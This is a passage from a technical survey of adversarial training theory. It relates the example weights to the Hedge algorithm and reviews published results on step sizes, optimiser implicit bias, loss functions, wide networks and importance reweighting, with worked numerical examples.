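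| Wang and colleagues, Theorem 8 | normalised | 1 < s ≤ 2 | robust margin within order (log n)/T of ρ |
| Wang and colleagues, Theorem 9 | normalised, accelerated | 1 < s ≤ 2 | robust margin within order (log n)/T² of ρ |
| Wang and colleagues, Theorem 9 | normalised, accelerated | 2 < s < ∞ | robust margin within order (log n)/T of ρ |

The last column uses two different measures, but Theorem 7 connects them. The theorem bounds the distance by a multiple of √C. For vectors of length one, 1 minus the cosine is half the squared distance, so 1 minus the cosine is at most a multiple of C. Normalised gradient descent therefore also has an error of order (log n)/T in the measure that Li and colleagues use.

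Charles and colleagues also show that an exact attack is not enough if the learner responds badly. In their setup, the trainer keeps every adversarial example so far and, in each round, replaces the model with any linear classifier that labels all of them correctly. Even with just two data points, an unlucky sequence of these classifiers can have a small margin for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features. This is the worst case over the trainer's choices, and a routine that always returned the maximum-margin classifier would solve the same problem in the first round. The gradient step doesn't need such a routine, because the example weights and the shrinkage term move v towards the largest robust margin.

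## Where the equivalence stops holding

In linear adversarial training, the example weights are Hedge weights because each score is a sum over past updates and the exponential loss turns that score into a weight of exp(−score). This is true however the updates are chosen. A different step size, optimiser or batch therefore changes the learner's plays and their results, but exp(−score) still gives the weights that Hedge would assign in response. A different loss changes the weight formula, and in a nonlinear model the scores are no longer sums over past updates.

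### Constant step sizes

Most trainers do not divide the step size by the loss. If the step size η is constant, each round's weight is η times the current loss, so the weight shrinks as training reduces the loss.

To see how fast it shrinks, recall that the learner's play w is the downhill gradient of ln L_adv. A small step αw lowers ln L_adv by about α‖w‖². Put α = ηL_adv, and the loss L after one step satisfies

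L_new ≈ L − ηL²‖w‖², and hence 1/L_new ≈ 1/L + η‖w‖².

The length of w tends to ρ, the largest robust margin, so 1/L grows by about ηρ² per step. This gives

L ≈ 1/(ηρ²t), αₜ ≈ 1/(ρ²t), α₁ + … + αₜ ≈ (ln t)/ρ².

The last two expressions do not depend on the step size η. A larger η lowers the loss sooner, and the lower loss cancels the effect of η on the weights of later rounds.

In the two-example run under attack, ρ was 0.347 and the round weights summed to 100 after 100 steps. With a constant η of 1, reaching the same total takes roughly 1.4 million steps, and reaching 200 takes roughly 250 billion.

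Feng and Paudice, in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analyse constant steps under max-norm attacks, with the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−score)). They assume full-batch steps, an exact attack and data that some linear classifier separates under attack. Starting from v = 0, they prove for every η > 0 that v converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. After t steps, its component along that direction is at least (1/ρ) ln(1 + ηρ²t/2), while its sideways component is at most a constant times ln ln t. The distance between the two directions is therefore of order

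(ln ln t)/(ln t).

The earlier proof by Li and colleagues needed steps exponentially small in the square root of the number of features and gave a distance of order 1/√(ln t).

The new proof also uses online learning, but not the game. It treats v as the play of online gradient descent and compares it with reference points that move outwards along the best direction. In each step, the squared distance from v to the reference point grows by at most 2η × (the reference point's loss − the loss of v), plus the squared length of the step. This is the standard inequality behind the regret bound for online gradient descent, except that here the reference point moves.

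Feng and Paudice also give a data set on which the rate is exact, with signed examples (½, ¼) and (½, ½) and a budget of ¼. For v = (a, b) with b positive, the attack moves the examples to (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼), so the robust scores are a/4 and (a + b)/4. The best direction is (1, 0), but the second example keeps adding to b. Its weight is about exp(−b/4) times that of the first, so b grows by about exp(−b/4) for each unit that a grows, which makes b about 4 ln(a/4). Since a is about 4 ln t, the ratio b/a approaches (ln ln t)/(ln t), which equals 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after a trillion. Normalised steps follow almost the same path, but a then grows in proportion to t, so b/a falls as (ln t)/t.

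The loss on any fixed data set falls as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, but no rate holds for all data sets at once. For any budget ε below 2 and any T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a single example on which the loss after T steps stays above a positive constant that depends only on ε, whatever η the trainer picks. With M = 4T², the example is

(2, 1/M, 1/M, …, 1/M),

with M² small features. Each is smaller than the budget, so the best direction gives them no weight. Gradient steps keep overshooting zero in these coordinates, and the attacker collects ε times the absolute value of every one. A large η produces large overshoots, and a small η leaves the first coordinate too small to help.

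For ε = 1 and T = 100, the recursion gives a loss above 17 for any η over about 0.007, and above 0.4 for any smaller η. The loss starts at 0.69. But this example has 1.6 billion small features, so it is evidence about the worst case and only weak evidence about typical data.

Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that on clean separable data, the logistic loss eventually decreases at every step, and that a step size proportional to T brings it down to order 1/T² after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Neither property carries over to adversarial training. On the constructed example, the loss tends to zero but rises infinitely often, because the small coordinates keep changing sign.

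Feng and Paudice note that the faster rates of Wang and colleagues do not extend to max-norm attacks. Their example shows that any proof for these attacks would at least have to let the rate depend on the number of features. Under normalised steps, the robust score of the example is α times a number that stays negative for the first T rounds, so the classifier gets the example wrong under attack throughout those rounds, whatever the choice of α.

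### What each optimiser converges to

Replacing gradient descent with another optimiser changes the kind of margin that training maximises. Steepest descent in a given norm finds the classifier whose lowest score on the training examples is largest relative to its size in that norm. In the ℓ1 norm, steepest descent is coordinate descent, which changes only the parameter with the largest gradient. In the max norm, it is sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount.

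Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the root of a running average of the squared gradient. Because of this, its updates do not shrink with the loss, and it gets much of the benefit of a normalised step automatically. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that full-batch Adam on clean separable data finds the same kind of classifier as sign descent. With learning rates that fall as t^(−2/3), the margin is within order (log t)/t^(1/3) of the largest possible. With rates that fall as 1/t, the bound on that gap is only of order 1/log t.

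The result assumes that Adam's stability constant is zero. Implementations add about 10⁻⁸ to the denominator. Once the gradients are much smaller than that, Adam behaves like gradient descent and approaches the largest Euclidean margin. Zhang and colleagues argue that people rarely train for that long, and their simulations with the constant included agree with their theory.

The signed example (0.8, 0.3) shows what these preferences mean for a max-norm attacker. The table gives the direction each optimiser reaches on clean data.

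| Optimiser | Norm that measures the size of v | Direction of v | Smallest max-norm attack that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.66 |
| Sign descent, or Adam with no stability constant | max norm | (1, 1) | 0.55 |

A classifier with the largest margin relative to the max norm of its weights is the most robust to attacks with an ℓ1 budget, because the amount an attack can reduce the margin depends on the dual norm of the weights. Coordinate descent is the optimiser that suits max-norm attacks. Mirror descent with a q-norm can come close to it when q is slightly above 1, but the bound of Wang and colleagues on the margin's shortfall contains a factor of 1/(q − 1), which grows without limit as q approaches 1.

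*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory of steepest descent to adversarial training with the exponential loss. In the limit of infinitely small steps, training reaches the largest robust margin relative to the optimiser's norm, for any attack norm. If the two norms are poorly matched, the bound on robust test error can be much larger. For a Euclidean solution under max-norm attacks, it can contain a term that grows with the number of features d. If only k features matter and each input has only k non-zero features, an attack of size ε contributes about εk to the ℓ1 bound and ε√(kd) to the ℓ2 bound, before both are divided by the square root of the sample size. With k = 4 and d = 512, these are about 4ε and 45ε. If the inputs are sparse but nearly every feature matters, the ℓ2 bound is smaller, even under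 a max-norm attack.

In simulations with dense inputs and a dense true classifier, coordinate descent and gradient descent generalised about equally well without an attack. Under adversarial training with few examples, their robust generalisation gaps (robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy) differed by more than 20 percentage points. At the largest attack budget that the data allow, all the optimisers reach the same classifier.

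The model's parameterisation also matters. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight vⱼ of a linear classifier with aⱼ² − bⱼ² and ran gradient descent on a and b. The model can still represent the same classifiers, but training now favours a small ℓ1 norm, and the results resembled those of coordinate descent.

The evidence on networks is less uniform. Gradient descent and sign descent both trained networks with one hidden layer to 100% robust accuracy on subsets of handwritten 2s and 7s with ε = 0.2, but sign descent was 4.11 points better on test data, averaged over three random seeds. On convolutional networks, gradient descent did better. The choice of optimiser therefore affects robustness in both cases, but the linear theory doesn't predict which optimiser will do better.

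### Minibatches and inexact attacks

In the equivalence, every step uses the whole training set, whereas in practice each step usually uses a small random batch. With a constant step size, harder examples still produce larger steps, and the average step over random batches equals the full-batch step. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier results showing that stochastic gradient descent on clean data still converges to the largest Euclidean margin.

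Dividing the step by the batch's loss can destroy the reweighting. The weights then sum to one within each batch, so an easy batch moves v about as far as a hard one. With one example per batch, every example has weight 1 whenever the trainer draws it, and v follows the plain average of the data. In the two-example data, that average points along (2, 1), which has half the margin of the best direction. A Euclidean attack doesn't change the direction of v.

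Dividing by the loss on the full data set would make the average play correct again, but would require a pass over all the data. The individual plays would also vary widely. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an example that holds nearly all the weight appears in one batch out of 500, and the play in that round is 500 times its normal size. Using a running average of recent batch losses instead avoids the extra pass and still divides easy and hard batches by similar numbers, but the rare large plays remain.

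The effect of an inexact attack depends on whether it falls short by the same fraction on every example. If an attack on a linear model shrinks each worst-case perturbation by the same factor κ, it does a fraction κ of the worst damage, and training is identical to exact adversarial training with budget κε. The attack still cancels in the example weights, and v converges to the best direction for the smaller budget. For the signed example (0.8, 0.3) and a max-norm budget of 0.3, a half-strength attack leads to the direction (0.65, 0.15), whose robust margin at the full budget is 0.487, compared with the best possible 0.5. The perturbation players' average regret does not vanish, so the regret theorem guarantees a robust margin of only about 0.32.

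The cancellation fails if the attack works better on some examples than on others. Suppose the worst perturbation would lower two examples' scores by 2 each, but the attack lowers the first by 2 and the second by only 1. The first example's weight relative to the second is then e ≈ 2.7 times what an exact attack would give. Training underweights the second example because the attack was too weak on it, however low its true robust score is. PGD with too few steps from a random starting point could cause this even with a linear classifier.

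### Logistic loss and cross-entropy

Write m for an example's score after the attack. The logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−m)) gives the example a weight, before rescaling, of

1/(1 + exp(m)) = exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)).

This is close to exp(−m) when m is large. The difference is below 5% for scores above 3 and below 1% for scores above 5. But for very negative scores, the weight levels off at 1. Hedge gives an example 7.4 times the weight of another whose score is 2 higher. The logistic loss gives it 7.1 times the weight if the scores are 3 and 5, but only 1.04 times if they are −5 and −3. The logistic loss therefore concentrates much less than Hedge on the worst examples early in training, or when the model never gets some examples right.

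The attack no longer cancels either, because these weights depend on the level of the scores as well as their differences. Lowering scores of 3 and 5 by 4 each reduces the ratio of their weights from 7.1 to 2.7. Dividing the gradient by the loss also no longer gives an exact weighted average. At a score of zero, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, so the shares total 0.72 instead of 1. To make the shares sum to one, a trainer has to divide by the average weight.

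On data that stay separable under attack, all the robust scores grow without limit, so the logistic weights approach Hedge's shares. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore treat the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses as having the same asymptotic behaviour.

Cross-entropy extends the formula to K labels. Let f_k be the model's score for label k, and let y be the correct label. The cross-entropy is ln(1 + S), where

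S = Σ over wrong labels k of exp(−(f_y − f_k)).

The example's weight is S/(1 + S), the total probability that the model gives to wrong labels. This is the logistic weight with m = −ln S. The gradient divides this weight among the wrong labels in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives the correct label probability 0.7 and two wrong labels 0.2 and 0.1, the example has weight 0.3, of which 0.2 goes to the first wrong label and 0.1 to the second.

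When S is small, each pair of an example and a wrong label has a weight close to exp(−(f_y − f_k)). For a linear model, this is Hedge with n(K − 1) options, where an option's loss in each round is how much the learner's play raises the correct label's lead over that wrong label. Having more options increases the regret bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. With 50,000 images and ten labels, there are 450,000 options, and the logarithm rises from 10.8 to 13.0.

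With more than two labels, the attack affects examples unequally even late in training. If v_k is the parameter vector for label k, an attack that aims at the wrong label k reduces the correct label y's lead over k by ε times the dual norm of v_y − v_k. Similar labels have similar vectors, so an attack can change their relative scores only a little, but it can change the relative scores of other pairs much more. The exact cancellation that Wang and colleagues use holds only if there are two labels or if every pair of label vectors is equally far apart.

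### Nonlinear networks

For a network with score f(θ, x), labels of ±1 and the exponential loss, the normalised gradient step still has the familiar form

−∇L/L = Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ), with pᵢ proportional to exp(−yᵢ f(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ)).

Hedge's weights, however, must depend on the sum of past payoffs, and in a network the scores no longer equal that sum.

Suppose a model's signed score on some example is θ², and training moves θ from 1 to 2 and then to 3. The gradient is 2θ, so the gradient times the step is 2 in the first round and 4 in the second, a total of 6, but the score rises by 8. The example's weight therefore falls by a factor of exp(8), while Hedge would reduce it by a factor of exp(6), which makes Hedge's weight 7.4 times larger. The network's gradient at each example also changes during training, as does the perturbation, whose effect on the score differs between examples.

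Defining each round's payoff as the actual change in score would make the weights multiplicative again. But that payoff depends on the value of θ at the start of the round, so a fixed alternative play has no well-defined payoff over the whole run. Without that benchmark, low regret for the learner no longer implies a large margin.

A weaker result still holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Zhu (2022), whose result Tsilivis and colleagues restate, studied adversarial training of these networks with infinitely small steps. They showed that the direction of θ converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest robust margin, provided that the loss goes to zero and each example's worst perturbation does not depend on the overall scale of the parameters. In that limit,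 θ is again a weighted sum of the examples' gradients, and only the examples with the lowest robust scores have positive weights. However, first-order conditions do not guarantee the largest margin in a nonlinear problem.

Even when training does head for the best solution, it can be very slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study ordinary training of a network with two ReLU neurons (units that output zero for negative inputs) on two points, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0. Once each neuron responds only to its own point, the boundary lies at

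(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the weight and bias of neuron i. The numerator converges to a number fixed by the starting values, while the denominator grows only as ln t. For almost every starting point that already classifies both examples correctly, the boundary therefore approaches 0 at a rate of exactly 1/ln t. The cause is the same shrinking of the round weights as in the linear case. Normalising the step is a riskier remedy here, since Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that large steps can overshoot and switch a ReLU neuron off permanently.

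### Very wide networks near their starting point

Some networks behave almost like linear models in their parameters. Near the starting point θ₀,

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀).

In a very wide network, small changes to many parameters can add up to a large change in the output while the gradients stay nearly constant. The change in score on a fixed input is then again close to a sum of past payoffs, with the gradient ∇f(θ₀, x) in place of x. The inner products between these gradients form the neural tangent kernel.

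Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, use this near-linearity in a regret argument for adversarial training. The trainer runs gradient descent and projects the parameters onto a small region around θ₀ after each step. The attack may be any rule that maps the current parameters and an input to an allowed perturbation. It can be inexact, and its output can jump when the parameters change slightly, so the loss under attack need not be continuous. Gao and colleagues handle this as in online learning, by letting the attack determine a new loss function in every round.

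Write ℓₜ(θ) for the loss of θ on the perturbed inputs of round t, and θ* for the parameters in the region with the lowest worst-case loss. The argument then resembles the one for mixtures of models:

min over t of ℓₜ(θₜ)
≤ (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(θₜ)
≤ (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(θ*) + Regret/T + curvature error
≤ (worst-case loss of θ*) + Regret/T + curvature error.

The curvature error measures how far the network is from linear, and it shrinks as the width grows.

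At least one round therefore produces a network that does nearly as well against the attack used in training as the best network in the region does against every attack. The guarantee does not cover stronger attacks. If the training attack leaves every input unchanged, the theorem still holds but describes only ordinary training. A stronger training attack makes the guarantee more informative.

The theorem also requires extremely wide networks. For H layers, a region of radius R and a tolerance κ, the width must be at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/κ⁷. With R = 1, H = 2 and κ = 0.1, this is 6.6 × 10¹¹, ignoring constant factors. Gao and colleagues remove the projection step for two-layer networks with smooth activations, and *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) does the same for ReLU networks.

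The online algorithm in this proof is gradient descent on the network's parameters, not Hedge over examples. Near-linearity in the parameters does not restore the n + 2 player game, because the attacker changes x, and ∇f(θ₀, x) can depend on x in a complicated way. Different examples then lose different amounts of margin, so the attack does not cancel in the weights. Similarly, Tsilivis and colleagues note that for any model linear in fixed nonlinear features, it is unclear even how to compute the robust margin without further assumptions about the features. The margin results also let the parameters grow without limit, whereas this proof keeps them near θ₀.

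Real adversarial training may leave this region anyway. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) reports that the kernel changes during adversarial training. Long training may also do harm even where the approximation is good. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), Fu and Wang showed in 2025 that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes such networks less robust. The theorem of Gao and colleagues is compatible with this because it bounds the training loss only in the best round, not the last.

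### Large steps in trained networks

The wide-network proof also uses very small steps, of order κ/(mH²) for width m. Feng and Paudice examined what happens at practical step sizes by tracking sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of parameter space, with the current perturbed inputs held fixed. Gradient descent with step size η diverges on a quadratic loss if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In ordinary full-batch training of networks, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays near it, while the loss fluctuates but falls over longer periods. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

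Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network, with 293,000 to 854,000 parameters, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. They used full-batch gradient descent and FGSM attacks with max-norm budgets of 2/255 to 4/255. Sharpness first rose, as in ordinary training, then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below 2/η. The pattern was the same with Euclidean budgets, with PGD, and on photographs of house numbers. When they replaced the attack with small random perturbations that changed at every step, sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so a constantly changing loss function alone does not explain the decline.

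A similar decline also provably occurs in a model with two parameters, a and b, which predicts b(a + input) and should output 0 when the input is 0. Without an attack, either a = 0 or b = 0 solves the problem, and training stops at a = 0 with b large and the sharpness just below 2/η. An attacker who shifts the input by δ can make a + δ non-zero, so only b = 0 removes the loss. Training then ends with both parameters near zero, where the sharpness is of order η + ε².

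These experiments do not test the Hedge correspondence directly, because they used squared error, which does not produce exponential example weights, and perturbation budgets of at most half the common 8/255. They show that the attack changes how stable training is at a given step size, which the linear results on clean data would not predict.

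## What the example weights mean

In the linear equivalence, training example i has a weight pᵢ proportional to exp(−its score). For a linear classifier with the exponential loss and normalised steps, these weights are a soft maximum over the examples' losses, a record of past payoffs, an opponent's mixed strategy and the dual variables of a margin problem. Some of these descriptions fail for other models and losses, so whether an argument still holds there depends on which description it uses.

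### A soft maximum over the examples

The soft-maximum reading needs the fewest assumptions. Write ℓᵢ for minus the score of example i, after the attack if there is one, so that the exponential loss L is the average of exp(ℓᵢ). Suppose an opponent chooses the shares p to make the weighted average of the ℓᵢ large, but pays a price for moving away from equal shares. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution, Σᵢ pᵢ ln(npᵢ), which is zero when the shares are equal and ln n when one example has everything. The opponent therefore maximises

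Σᵢ pᵢℓᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ ln(npᵢ).

The divergence is the negative entropy plus the constant ln n, so this is the FTRL problem that produced Hedge, with a step of 1 and −ℓᵢ as the total past loss. The best pᵢ is therefore proportional to exp(ℓᵢ), which is the weight inside the gradient. Scaling the shares to sum to one gives npᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ)/L, and hence ln(npᵢ) = ℓᵢ − ln L. When we substitute this into the objective, the ℓᵢ cancel and only ln L remains:

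ln L = max over p of [ Σᵢ pᵢℓᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ ln(npᵢ) ].

The log of the loss, ln L, is between the average ℓᵢ and the largest ℓᵢ, and it is at most ln n below the largest. For scores of 0.5 and 0.125, the average ℓᵢ is −0.31, the largest is −0.125, and ln L is −0.295.

Because the best p is unique, Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of ln L as Σᵢ pᵢ∇ℓᵢ, with p held fixed. This gradient equals ∇L/L by the chain rule, so a gradient step of constant size α on ln L is the normalised step.

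None of this requires a linear model, so the interpretation also holds for a neural network at any point in training if the loss is exponential and each step uses the whole training set. With minibatches, the soft maximum covers only the current batch.

Cross-entropy can also take the place of ℓᵢ, if the trainer minimises the log of the average exponentiated cross-entropy. An example's weight is then proportional to 1 divided by the probability the model gives to the correct label, so an example whose correct label gets probability 0.1 has nine times the weight of one whose correct label gets 0.9. Ordinary training on the average cross-entropy gives every example's loss equal weight. The logistic weights in the previous section multiply the gradients of the scores, not of the losses.

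### A record of past payoffs

For a linear model, an example's score is the sum of the contributions from the learner's past plays, so a high weight means that the learner has done poorly on that example over the whole run, not necessarily at the latest step. In the two-example run, late steps raise both scores equally, and the second example keeps its larger weight because of the early steps. The first three rounds produced 59% of the final gap between the scores.

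The KL penalty also matters less over time. Wang and colleagues write the weighting player's rule as the total payoff over all rounds plus a single KL term. Dividing by the number of rounds T gives the average payoff plus a penalty that shrinks as 1/T when the round weights are constant. The weights therefore concentrate on the examples with the lowest average scores, and the soft maximum becomes a hard one.

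If the trainer adds weight decay, which multiplies v by a number slightly below 1 at every step, old plays count for less than recent ones. In a nonlinear network, where scores are not sums of past payoffs, an example that the network learned and later forgot has the same weight as a never-learned example with the same score.

### The hardest mixture and the support vectors

As a mixed strategy, p is the weighting player's distribution over examples. The hardest mixture is the one that leaves the learner's best response with the smallest payoff, and the weights start at equal shares, which are usually easier. How quickly they become hard follows from a bound that Ji and Telgarsky prove for clean data. With round weight 1 and no example longer than 1, the weights after t steps satisfy

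‖Aᵀpₜ‖² ≤ γ² + (2 ln n)/t,

where γ is the largest margin and also the smallest value that ‖Aᵀp‖ can take. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, about 6,600 steps are enough to bring ‖Aᵀp‖ below 0.11. This bound covers the latest weights, whereas the general regret theorem covers only an average over rounds. It doesn't extend to networks, where nothing ensures that the weights approach an equilibrium.

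An example's weight in the hardest mixture is its dual variable in the margin problem, which measures how much the largest margin would rise if that example became slightly easier. At the limit of the two-example run, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Adding 0.01 to the second example's score for every classifier of length one therefore raises the largest margin by 0.008, while the same change to the first example raises it by only 0.002. The weights don't rank the examples by difficulty, since both examples have the same margin at the limit.

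An example that lies further from the boundary than the closest ones has a dual variable of zero, because making it easier wouldn't increase the smallest margin. The examples with positive limiting weights are therefore all support vectors, the training examples closest to the best boundary. If an example's margin exceeds the smallest by 0.1, its weight relative to the support vectors falls by a factor of e each time v grows by 10. The limiting weights need not be unique. For instance, two copies of a support vector can split its weight in any proportion. Only the combined vector Aᵀp is the same for all optimal weights.

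The upper limit that the length of the learner's play sets on the largest margin also holds under attack. Take any shares p, any signed perturbation q within the budget and any direction u of length one. The robust margin of u is at most Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ·u + q·u, which is at most the length of Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + q. So

ρ ≤ ‖Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + q‖.

After ten rounds of the attacked two-example run, this gives an upper limit of 0.352 on ρ, and the current robust margin gives a lower limit of 0.271. The upper limit holds whatever algorithm chose the weights, even with a weak attack, but only for a linear model.

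### How far the weights move

Wang and colleagues define the path length of the weights as

V_T = Σₜ ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖₁²,

the sum over rounds of the squared change. Squaring makes abrupt moves expensive. If the weights cover a fixed distance in k equal steps instead of one, the path length is k times smaller. In the clean two-example run, the weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8), which would cost 0.36 in one jump. The actual path length is about 0.06, however long the run lasts. The perceptron on the same data jumps between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its path length grows by about 1.6 per update.

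When the weights follow a short path, the learner's old information about its opponent stays nearly correct, which keeps regret low. The weights can still be far from the hardest mixture, since weights that never move have a path length of zero wherever they are.

In Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues, the margin's shortfall for a momentum-based form of mirror descent contains a term proportional to V_T/T². This term falls only as 1/T if V_T grows in proportion to T, but if V_T stays bounded, the whole shortfall falls as 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. They expect the weights to change very slowly late in training, but leave open how to turn this into a rate that depends on the data. For plain gradient descent with round weight ½, the inequalities that Ji and Telgarsky use already imply that V_T is at most 4 ln n.

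### Fixed importance weights are Hedge's starting weights

People who train classifiers on unbalanced data often multiply each example's loss by a fixed number. This is importance weighting, and the number is usually larger for classes that are rarer in the training data than in the data the classifier will face. With a multiplier cᵢ and the exponential loss, the weight inside the gradient becomes

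pᵢ ∝ cᵢ exp(−zᵢ·v).

At v = 0, the shares are proportional to the cᵢ. After that, each share changes by the same multiplicative rule as before, so the multipliers only set Hedge's starting weights.

Since cᵢ exp(−score) equals exp(−(score − ln cᵢ)), multiplying an example's loss by cᵢ is also equivalent to deducting ln cᵢ from its score. A multiplier of 256 deducts about 5.5, which is a lot when scores are near zero but very little when they are in the hundreds. In the table, we multiply the first example's loss by 256 in the clean two-example run.

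| Round | Weights, equal start | Weights, 256:1 start | Margin, equal start | Margin, 256:1 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.996, 0.004) | 0.224 | 0.001 |
| 10 | (0.22, 0.78) | (0.32, 0.68) | 0.378 | 0.098 |
| 100 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.441 | 0.412 |
| 1,000 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.447 | 0.444 |

The direction of v lags behind the weights, as it does in the run with equal starting weights. The multiplier's effect on the direction shrinks roughly as (ln c)/‖v‖. With a constant ordinary step size of 1, v grows so slowly that the weighted run would take about a billion steps to get as far as it does here in 100.

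Starting weights can also help. If we multiply the second example's loss by 4, the run starts at (0.2, 0.8), and every play points in the best direction. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), a paper on weighting the loss when retraining a network's last layer, similarly summarises earlier work as showing that importance weights don't alter the learned model on separable data but can speed up convergence when classes are unbalanced.

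All of this assumes that some classifier labels every example correctly under attack, so that the scores can grow without limit. If the attack budget is too large for any classifier to do this, the parameters can settle at a finite point where the multipliers still matter.

### Experiments on reweighting

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether nonlinear networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but by the end they had no clear relationship to the fraction of test images that the network classified as dogs.

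On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison understates the effect of the weights, because the 82% figure uses a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting, which removes much of the random variation. It therefore does not show that changing the weights mattered no more than changing the random seed.

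The effect of importance weights also faded when BERT, a language model, was fine-tuned to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning, but only after more than 100 epochs. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so the weights can matter a great deal in ordinary use even if they don't affect the model that training eventually converges to.

Several changes to the training procedure preserved some of the effect:

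- An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, did so. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.
- Weights still affected a residual network after 1,000 epochs when it used batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network. The effect vanished without it. Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism.
- Removing examples from one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

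The Hedge account explains the results for L2 penalties and for removal. An L2 penalty keeps the scores finite, so a fixed deduction from them never becomes negligible. Dropout doesn't penalise large parameters. Removing an example gives it a starting weight of zero, which multiplicative updates can't change.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains these findings using margins and the implicit bias of gradient descent. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as in Group DRO, which repeatedly raises the weights of groups with high losses. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the unweighted average loss.

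For a linear classifier with the logistic loss and linearly independent inputs, any method that reweights the training examples provably reaches the maximum-margin direction if its weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small enough. The theorem doesn't cover methods whose weights for some examples tend to zero.

With squared loss, the conclusion is similar but the reason is different. Each gradient step on a linear model adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the labels exactly, so any reweighting that drives the training error to zero must reach it. Zhai and colleagues prove that very wide networks trained with reweighted squared loss also produce nearly the same outputs as unweighted ones, and that the difference shrinks as the width grows. They have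 no such theorem for unpenalised networks with the logistic loss, because the parameters grow without limit and the near-linear approximation fails.

Their main experiment used a 784-parameter linear model, squared loss and six handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. Ordinary training, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters, even with an L2 penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the three models differed, but none still fitted the training data. The experiment checks the theorem but is too small to be evidence about practical networks.

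They prove a general version of the trade-off. If a wide network with an L2 penalty gets its squared loss below a small number κ, its outputs differ from those of the unweighted, unpenalised network by at most order √κ, apart from an error that vanishes with width. So a penalty preserves the effect of the weights only if it noticeably worsens the fit. The same thing happens with the two-example data when we add (μ/2)‖v‖² to ln L. With μ = 1, the ratio of the second parameter to the first is 0.67 for equal weights and 0.005 for weights of 256:1. With μ = 0.0001, the ratios are 1.999 and 1.993.

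Newer work mostly examines the early phase. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four classes of digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without re-weighting, the network separated the two large classes by step 40, the large classes from the small ones by step 150, and the two small classes at step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

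They explain this with a simplified model that uses squared loss and treats each example's internal representation as freely trainable. In that model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix. With a 10:1 imbalance, the network learns to separate the large classes about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as fast as the small ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make these times equal without changing the end state. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication of Byrd and Lipton's tests, also found that weighting had an early effect that faded, and that an L2 penalty partly restored it.

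Early stopping is not a reliable fix because the trainer must know when to stop. Zhai and colleagues also cite large comparisons in which reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training on realistic data, even with early stopping.

### Changes that last

A trainer who wants a lasting preference for some examples can change their margins by dividing their scores by a constant. Unlike subtracting a constant, this changes each score by an amount that grows with the score. In the two-example data, halving the second example's score moves the best direction from (1, 2) to (1, 4), and more training doesn't move it back. Zhai and colleagues report that, in a loss with both kinds of adjustment, only the multiplicative one affects the final classifier. When the loss is exponential, the additive one is equivalent to an importance weight.

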